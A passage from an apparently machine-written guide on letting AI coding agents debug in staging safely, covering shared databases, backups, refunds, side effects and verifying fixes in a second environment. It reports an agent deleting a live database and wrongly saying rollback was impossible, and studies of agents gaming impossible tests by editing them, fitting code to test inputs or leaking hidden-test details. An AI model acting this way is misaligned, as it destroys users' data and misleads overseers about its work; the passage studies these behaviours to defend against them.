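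The PocketOS agent had to find a token to reach production, but Replit's agent didn't need one because the preview Lemkin was working on used the same database as the live app. Its instructions were therefore the only barrier between the agent and the live data. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the preview and the live app might share a database.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for what it considers a pet project, and notes that Lemkin never published his full prompts. The loss may have been smaller than the headlines suggested, but the bad advice about recovery would have been just as harmful in a larger business. After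 a deletion, a person should check the hosting company's restore page before believing an agent that says the data is gone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. Under the first version of the split, reported in Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, new apps started with an empty production database. Replit's *Development and production databases* now states that the agent can change the development database but can only read production, through a continually updated read-only copy. (Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, a route that the next part of the report covers.)

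Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Replit's separation of databases covers only those it manages. If a user adds the address of an outside production database to an app's settings, the agent's access depends on the permissions that come with that address.

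Replit suggests checking which database an app uses by creating a record in the live app and looking for it in the production database. A developer at the shop can do the reverse by placing an order in staging under an unmistakable name, then searching for it in production. If the order appears there, the two environments share a database, even if their settings list separate ones.

### Choosing the data

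A branch contains the same customer records as its original, so the team must also decide what data to give the agent. The team can invent data, mask a production copy by replacing names and other identifying values, or use the copy unchanged.

The choice affects which faults the agent can find. In the orders example, the agent checked 50,000 older orders and found that all had a currency. But suppose the shop once sold to Canada, 300 of those orders were in Canadian dollars, and the migration marked every order as US dollars. The check would miss these 300 errors because it only looks for missing currencies.

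**Synthetic data** is invented, usually by a script. It would contain the Canadian orders only if the person who wrote the script remembered to include them. It's good enough to reproduce the checkout failure, which affects every new order, and it exposes no customer data if the agent writes it to a log. It is least useful for finding problems caused by old records that break rules nobody wrote down. For example, Replit's list of risky changes includes adding a uniqueness rule to a table whose existing rows may violate it, but generated rows will probably satisfy it.

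**Masked data** would reveal the Canadian orders if the masking left countries and prices unchanged. It is also as large as the real database, so a migration takes about as long as it would in production. But masking can remove the details that trigger a bug. If checkout fails on the apostrophe in "O'Brien" and the masking script turns every name into "Customer 123", the agent won't find the bug. Masked rows can also still identify people. Someone who knows when a neighbor bought an expensive bicycle may be able to find the order and read the neighbor's other purchases.

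**A full production copy** preserves the unusual rows exactly, along with all of the shop's customer data. Read-only access doesn't stop those records from reaching logs or the model provider. For example, Replit's agent can't alter a production database through the read-only copy, but it can read customer records and repeat them.

For the orders service, the team can start with synthetic data and add a few rows for each odd case it finds, such as a Canadian order. If the agent can't reproduce a fault with that data, the team can create a masked copy. The team should mask the data before creating the agent's branch. If it masks the data on the branch itself, the branch's history may still contain the original rows, which a point-in-time restore would bring back.

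A full copy of the production database is hard to justify for routine debugging. If one is unavoidable, it needs the same access limits as production. In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts code repositories, loaded a copy of its production database into staging every day and restricted direct access to both.

### How GitLab's backups failed

On January 31, 2017, a GitLab engineer accidentally deleted much of the company's production database during a long repair, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). GitLab had a primary database server and a secondary one that kept a live copy. Heavy load had broken the copying, and to restart it, the engineers had to empty the data directory on the secondary server. At about 23:30, one of them began emptying the directory on the primary server instead, whose address differed by a single digit. The engineer stopped the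 command within a second or two, but it had already deleted around 300 GB.

GitLab had several ways to recover, and most of them failed.

- The secondary server was no use because the engineers had already emptied it.

- The daily backups didn't exist. The backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error every time. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.

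- The hosting provider offered disk snapshots, but GitLab hadn't turned them on for its database servers because it assumed that the other methods were sufficient.

- The daily copy in staging was almost 24 hours old.

By chance, an engineer had loaded a fresher copy into staging about six hours before the deletion, to prepare for a load test. GitLab restored production from that copy. The transfer took around 18 hours because staging used cheap disks that delivered only about 60 megabits per second. GitLab estimates that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

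GitLab routinely deleted webhooks from its staging copies so that tests wouldn't trigger real notifications. A webhook is an address that a system notifies automatically when something happens. Deleting them left the copy incomplete as a backup, so the engineers set up a second database from the original snapshot, exported the webhooks and imported them into production.

GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. An agent could make the engineer's mistake faster, but the backup folder would be empty either way.

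### A backup beyond the agent's reach

The shop should keep at least one backup that the agent can't change or delete with any credential it has or could find by searching. A branch doesn't qualify, and neither does a replica (a live copy like GitLab's secondary server), which repeats a mistaken deletion moments later. Replit's daily backups are complete copies, but its customers manage them in the same place as the database, so a backup kept with a second company or in a second account is safer.

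It's also better for the outside account to fetch the backups with a read-only credential for production, so that they can't be altered from production. If the production server sends them instead, it needs a credential for the outside account, and an agent that reaches the server may find it. If the server must send them, that credential should let it add files but not replace or remove them. The team also has to store the backups' encryption key outside the main account, or the deletion of that account could make them unreadable.

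A timed restore drill shows whether the backup works.

1. A colleague picks a random moment in the past week, announces that the production database was lost at that moment and starts a clock.

2. The person on call finds the newest backup from before then. They may use only the written instructions and the logins that would remain if the main account were gone. They don't ask an agent what can be recovered.

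3. They restore the backup in an empty environment that blocks all outgoing traffic. A production copy may contain unsent emails and live webhooks, and its programs could start sending as soon as they run.

4. They compare the restored orders with the payment provider's list of charges up to the chosen moment. This gives an independent count of the missing orders.

5. They run the checkout test on the restored database, then stop the clock.

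The team records how long the restore took and how many orders were missing. These figures replace the guesses of eight hours and 240 orders in the shop's earlier loss estimate. Transferring the data can take much of the restore time. At the 60 megabits per second that GitLab got from its staging disks, the shop's 40 GB would take about 89 minutes.

Between drills, a separate program should check every day that a new backup has arrived and is about the expected size. GitLab relied on failure messages, so when those stopped arriving, a broken backup looked the same as a working one. The check needs to allow for the hosting company's backup rules. Replit, for instance, skips the daily backup of a database that nobody has used for 24 hours.

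### What a restore can't take back

In June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent some of its subscribers an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". NextTV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* (2021) reports that the body was a single sentence stating that only integration tests used this template. The company apologized on Twitter about an hour later and blamed an intern, according to the Washington Examiner (2021). It didn't explain how a test came to use a real mailing list. The email did little harm because it was practically empty, but restoring a database could not have removed it from anyone's inbox.

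HBO Max's apology was a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that can't be rolled back. If the shop's agent charges a real card by mistake, the compensating action is a refund. A refund rarely reverses the charge perfectly. The customer may see both entries on a statement, the money may take days to return, and the payment provider may keep its fee.

The team has to carry out compensating actions, such as refunds, or at least list them, before a rollback. Suppose someone left a live payment key in the staging settings and the agent placed 12 test orders with a real card. Restoring the database first would delete the orders, which are the easiest record of which charges to refund. The team should export the orders, compare them with the payment provider's list of charges, make the refunds and then restore the database. The comparison is necessary because the exported orders could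 miss some charges. In the original checkout fault, the charge went through but the order row was never saved.

A program that restarts after taking a payment may charge the customer twice. AI Engineer, a conference organizer, gives the example of a program that charges a card, then fails to send the receipt. If the program saved the result of the charge, it can restart and send only the receipt, but if that record is lost, it can't tell whether it has already charged the customer. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with each charge. If the provider receives the same key twice, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again.

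A database restore also resets the order counter, so two test orders can get the same number. A restored program that repeats its random numbers can cause the same problem. If the web program uses order numbers as idempotency keys, the payment provider returns the first order's result for the second order, and the checkout test passes even though the provider made no new charge. GitLab raised every counter in its restored database by 100,000 to avoid reusing numbers. The shop can do the same after each restore, or create keys that don't depend on the order number.

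### Handling each outside effect

Preventing these effects in staging is better than compensating for them. Suppose the orders service, which charges cards and sends emails, also sends each paid order to a warehouse and books a courier. The team can choose a different way to prevent each effect.

| Outside effect | Method in staging | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Card charge | The payment provider's test mode | The live key and settings, and how real banks respond |
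| Confirmation email | A fake mail server that stores every message | Whether other companies' servers accept the email |
| Order sent to the warehouse | A held queue | The warehouse's reply and what the shop does with it |
| Courier booking | One real booking, then a cancellation | Large numbers of bookings, and failures on the courier's side |

The payment provider's test mode is a better test of the checkout than a fake service the team wrote, because the provider's own software checks the request. A fake would repeat the team's misunderstandings of what the provider expects. It is still useful for rare cases, such as when the provider accepts the charge but doesn't reply.

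For email, a fake mailbox is enough, since the agent mainly needs to confirm that one message went to the right customer with the right total. But it can't show whether the message would arrive. GitLab's backup warnings would have appeared in a fake mailbox as normal, because the program sent them and the failure came when a real mail server rejected them. The team can test delivery by occasionally sending a message to a real mailbox of its own.

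A held queue stores outgoing messages until someone approves their delivery. While a message is still in the queue, the team can undo it by restoring the queue together with the database. This suits messages to the warehouse, where a mistake could send a real parcel. A person can check the address on a queued order and delete the order. If the queue releases messages automatically after a delay, it protects the shop only when somebody looks in time.

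The courier in this example has no test mode, so the team must choose between a fake booking and a real one. A real booking is the more thorough test, but the courier may charge for it, and the cancellation could fail. The agent shouldn't be able to make bookings freely, but the team can give it a command that makes a single booking, records the reference number outside the database and cancels the booking within minutes. If the cancellation fails, the command should alert a person, who can phone the courier.

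Disclosed data can't be taken back the way a payment can be refunded. If the agent puts a password in a public code repository, the team can replace it and make the old one useless, but it can't replace a customer's home address or purchase history. The recipient may agree to delete its copy, but the shop can't check that it did. The team can only prevent this harm beforehand, by choosing data that it would accept seeing published.

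## Checking a fix before it leaves staging

When the agent reports that checkout works again, the team has to decide whether to release the repair. A passing test in staging is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with write access can make the test pass without fixing the code. The result also depends on the database, the settings and the running programs, all of which the agent can change.

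### False passes without bad intent

An agent that is honestly trying to repair the orders service could get a false pass in several ways.

- It adds a column by hand. The repaired code also stores an exchange rate for each order, so the agent creates an "exchange_rate" column in the staging database but never writes a migration for it. Production won't have the column, and every order will fail there.

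- It restarts the worker. Emails start going out again, and the agent credits its latest edit. But the worker had frozen after running for six hours, and it will freeze again.

- It clears the queue. Messages from before the migration had no currency, and they were crashing the worker. Production's queue may hold the same kind of message at the moment of release.

- It changes a setting. The agent sets DEFAULT_CURRENCY to US dollars in the web container, and the code now relies on a setting that exists nowhere else.

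Each of these changes makes the validation less reliable, because the code was tested together with a change that will stay behind in staging. Engineers use the term "configuration drift" for differences between the configuration declared in a team's files and the one actually running. *Publish changes between environments*, from the documentation for Quickbase, a platform for building business apps, warns that changes made outside the usual path from development to production can make later releases fail and permanently destroy data in the affected tables.

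### Agents that exploit the tests

An agent can also make a test pass without fixing the fault, most simply by editing the test to expect the wrong result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do such things by giving them tasks with no honest solution. It took 349 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. One version of each task altered a single expected result, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer was 2. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agent was told to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests, so it could pass only by breaking the instructions.

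GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong result. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as writing code that recognizes the test's input, returning a different answer each time the test calls a function, or redefining "equals" so comparisons always succeed.

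These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which can usually be solved honestly. But impossible tests can arise by accident in staging. For example, an old checkout test might pass only if an order can be saved without a currency. Once the migration makes the currency required, no correct fix can pass that test, and the agent has the same choice as in the experiment.

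Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code to fit the tests' exact inputs. Letting the agent hand the task over to a person cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped Opus 4.1 much less. Giving agents repeated attempts with feedback raised the average rate on those tasks from 33% to 38%, which is another reason to limit test rounds, as Stripe does.

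All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the altered puzzles on three newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Each time an agent passed, it had fitted its code to the wrong test. No agent left an edited test behind, although the setup allowed it, so read-only tests would have made no difference. Ghosh also ran hidden checks on a copy of the agent's files, taken after the agent's container had stopped, so the agent could neither read the checks nor change the files during them.

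Exploits can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

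One of Sol's methods was to include code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. This is a risk for anyone who relies on hidden tests, because they stay hidden only if the agent's code can't read them and send back information about them.

### The two-environment procedure

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes between changes to the test environment, changes to the tests, and code that fits only the visible tests. A team can guard against all three by checking the fix in a second environment the agent never enters. After the agent commits its change, an automated pipeline runs the remaining steps with credentials the agent doesn't have.

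1. Debug in one environment. The agent may change whatever its task requires there.

2. Commit the change. The commit must contain everything the repair needs, including migrations, settings and the list of required libraries.

3. Build a second environment from the commit alone. The pipeline copies no files, images, volumes or environment variables from the first one. It starts with a clean copy of the data, such as a database branch from before the agent began, and runs the committed migrations on it.

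4. Run tests that the agent can't edit. The pipeline takes them from a protected repository and adds a few that the agent hasn't seen. The agent's own tests can run too, but they shouldn't decide the outcome. The results of the hidden tests go to a person, and the second environment has no network route back to the agent.

5. Confirm that the old version still fails. The pipeline builds the code without the repair in the same way and runs the same tests on it.

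6. Compare the declared configuration with the actual one. The pipeline lists the tables, settings and libraries in both environments. A difference probably means that the agent changed something by hand, and the change belongs either in the commit or nowhere.

7. Discard both environments, after saving the test results and the log of the agent's commands.

The third step has to start from the whole commit because a repair can change its own requirements. If the pipeline reuses an environment built for the earlier version, a correct repair that needs a newer library will fail. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) avoids this by working out the requirements for each version separately and running each version three times in new containers. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check for the opposite error, in which code passes only because of leftover data files or extra environment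 variables. The check reruns passing code in a sandbox without them.

The fifth step matters because agents often rely on tests that would have passed before the repair. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol chose to run while fixing bugs from 110 tasks, then reran them on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. For instance, an agent repairing a fault in how dates appear in different countries might test only that the program returns text, which the faulty program also did. In 23.8% of the attempts without added feedback, the agent submitted its repair with no better evidence than checks like these.

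Telling the agent that its test also passed on the faulty code reduced such submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to consider its evidence. It had no detectable effect on how many bugs the agent fixed, and on another model the information added nothing to the reminder. The check is therefore more useful to the person judging the repair than to the agent. It is also quick, taking a median of 11 seconds per attempt in this experiment.

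A set of tests can fail on the old version, pass on the new one and still miss many faults. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, froze a set of twelve checks and ran it on ten deliberately faulty versions of a program. The person who specified the faults hadn't designed the tests' inputs. The checks caught five faults. Three of the others had no effect with any input the tests used, and two corrupted internal data that no check examined. In the orders service, a test with only American customers would miss a fault in Canadian orders, and a test that reads only the database would miss a wrong price in the queue. Ten faults are too few to give a general detection rate, but the two causes suggest adding more varied inputs and checking more of the data the program changes.

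### Checking the repaired checkout

Suppose the agent has made all four changes described earlier, to the database, the worker, the queue and the settings. The checkout test passes in the agent's own environment, and the agent commits only its edits to the checkout code.

The pipeline then builds three versions, each with its own copy of the database.

| Version | Expected result of the checkout test |
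|---|---|
| Before the migration | Pass |
| With the migration but without the repair | Fail, because the order has no currency |
| With the migration and the repair | Pass |

The middle version must fail. If the pipeline went back to the code and database from before the migration, checkout would work and the test would seem unable to detect the fault. The error message matters too, since the team learns nothing about the currency if the version fails because the database didn't start.

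On the first run, the repaired version fails because the exchange_rate column doesn't exist. The agent receives that error, writes the missing migration and commits again. All three versions now give the expected results.

Comparing the configurations then turns up DEFAULT_CURRENCY, a setting that exists only in the agent's environment. The tests missed it because the code uses it only when the customer's country is unknown, and every test customer has a country. The team can add the setting to the commit, but a person should first decide whether US dollars is the right default.

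Tests in a new environment miss the faults in the queue and the worker, because the environment starts with an empty queue and a fresh worker, just as staging did after the agent's cleanup and restart. The team needs a test that sends the worker a message in the old format to catch the queue fault, and has to keep the worker running for more than six hours to catch the freeze. The test results don't show either problem, but the agent's command log contains signs of both, so the reviewer should check it for deletions and restarts.

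The extra environments add little to the cost. If each of the three builds runs for 15 minutes at the invented rate of 0.40 dollars an hour, they cost 0.30 dollars per task, or 12 dollars a day for the shop's 40 tasks.

### What a pass leaves untested

Production has more data than staging, which affects how long a migration takes. A direct change to a table blocks that table until the change is finished, according to PlanetScale, a database host that sells a way around this problem. If a migration takes 6 seconds on staging's 50,000 orders and the time grows in proportion, it will take 84 seconds on production's 700,000 (the 6 seconds and the 700,000 are invented). At 20 orders an hour, the shop would probably delay no more than one customer, while a shop with 20 orders a minute would delay about 28.

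Traffic also differs. A test places one order at a time, but in production two customers may try to buy the last bicycle at the same moment. During a release, the old and new versions of the web program may both be running and writing to the same table.

Permissions can differ between staging and production even if the code and tables are identical. In staging, the web program might log in as the database owner. In production, it might log in as a user who can write only to certain columns, which may not include the new ones. Every order would then fail with a permission error that could not occur in staging.

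The payment provider can treat the two environments differently too. Its test mode might accept a charge in Canadian dollars even if the shop's live account isn't set up for that currency.

A trial run on a full-size, masked copy of production data would show whether the fix works at production volume. The team can compare permissions in staging and production directly. Some of the remaining differences will appear only after the release, so the team needs to release the fix in a way that limits the harm.

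### Review, gradual release and a way back

Before the release, a person reviews the change and takes responsibility for it. *AURA* (2026) describes agents that diagnose faults in a company's recommendation systems and suggest code changes. A named person owns every change that ships, and so has a clear reason to read it properly. For the orders service, the reviewer should receive the code, the results for all three versions, the configuration differences and a list of destructive commands. The exact database commands are worth including because, as PlanetScale notes, the tools that generate migrations don't always display them.

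The team can then release the new checkout gradually by sending 5% of orders to a canary and watching for errors. At 20 orders an hour, the canary would process one order an hour. If only Canadian orders fail and they make up 2% of the total (an invented share), the canary would receive a failing order about once every 50 hours. A gradual release limits how many customers a fault affects, but for a small shop, an afternoon without errors is little evidence that the new checkout works.

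The team can't roll out the migration to 5% of customers first, because every version of the web application uses the same database. They can instead split the migration into steps that work with both old and new code.

1. Add the currency column, but leave it optional. The old code continues to work.

2. Release the code that fills in the currency for new orders, starting with the canary.

3. Fill in the currency for old orders in small batches, so that no single change blocks the table for long.

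4. Make the column required once every order has a currency and no old code is running.

The team can go back to the old code at any time until the last step. After that, it must make the column optional again before going back. It shouldn't remove the column, because that would destroy the currencies recorded since the release. The original migration went straight to a required column, which broke the old code immediately. Replit's *Production Databases* lists this mistake, adding a required field without a default value, among changes that can break existing code.

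Neon describes another approach, in which the team saves a snapshot of production and then replaces the whole production database with a snapshot of the development one. This avoids merging the two databases, which Neon considers unsafe once they have diverged. The team can restore the saved snapshot, but the new version lacks anything customers wrote to production after the two databases separated. If the shop copied its database at 09:00 and replaced production at 17:00, it would lose 160 orders unless it added them back. Neon acknowledges this loss and recommends the method mainly where production is read-only or its data is disposable, so an online shop should use migrations instead.

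### A mistake that arrives by the approved route

Replit's agent can only read an app's production database, but its mistakes can still damage that database. When the user publishes the app, Replit compares the structures of the development and production databases and runs migrations to apply the differences to production.

This comparison would catch the agent's forgotten exchange_rate column, so the column would reach production even without a written migration. It would also pick up changes the agent never meant to release. Suppose the shop's developer builds the app on Replit, and the agent finds a "gift_message" column that is empty in every test order. It removes the column to tidy up, and all the tests pass. In production, the column holds messages from real customers, and an ordinary release would delete them, even though the agent used only its permitted access to the development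 database.

To guard against this, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a preview of the app on a migrated copy of production and waits for the user's approval before changing the real database. These steps depend on someone paying attention. For example, if the agent has renamed a column, the user has to confirm that it is a rename, or publishing drops the old column's data. The preview would reveal the missing gift messages only if someone opened an old order that had one.

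Publishing a repair to production leaves out triggers, which are actions a database performs automatically when a row changes, and grants, which are permissions. If the agent fixed checkout with a trigger that fills in the currency, the fix would work in development but be missing from production. A single test order in the preview would probably reveal this, because the preview is a copy of production.

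A team that traces what its agent can reach should include the release process as well as credentials and network routes. The approval step should show how many production rows each change affects. A reviewer might approve "remove column gift_message" without much thought, but would probably stop at "delete 12,400 customers' gift messages" (an invented figure).
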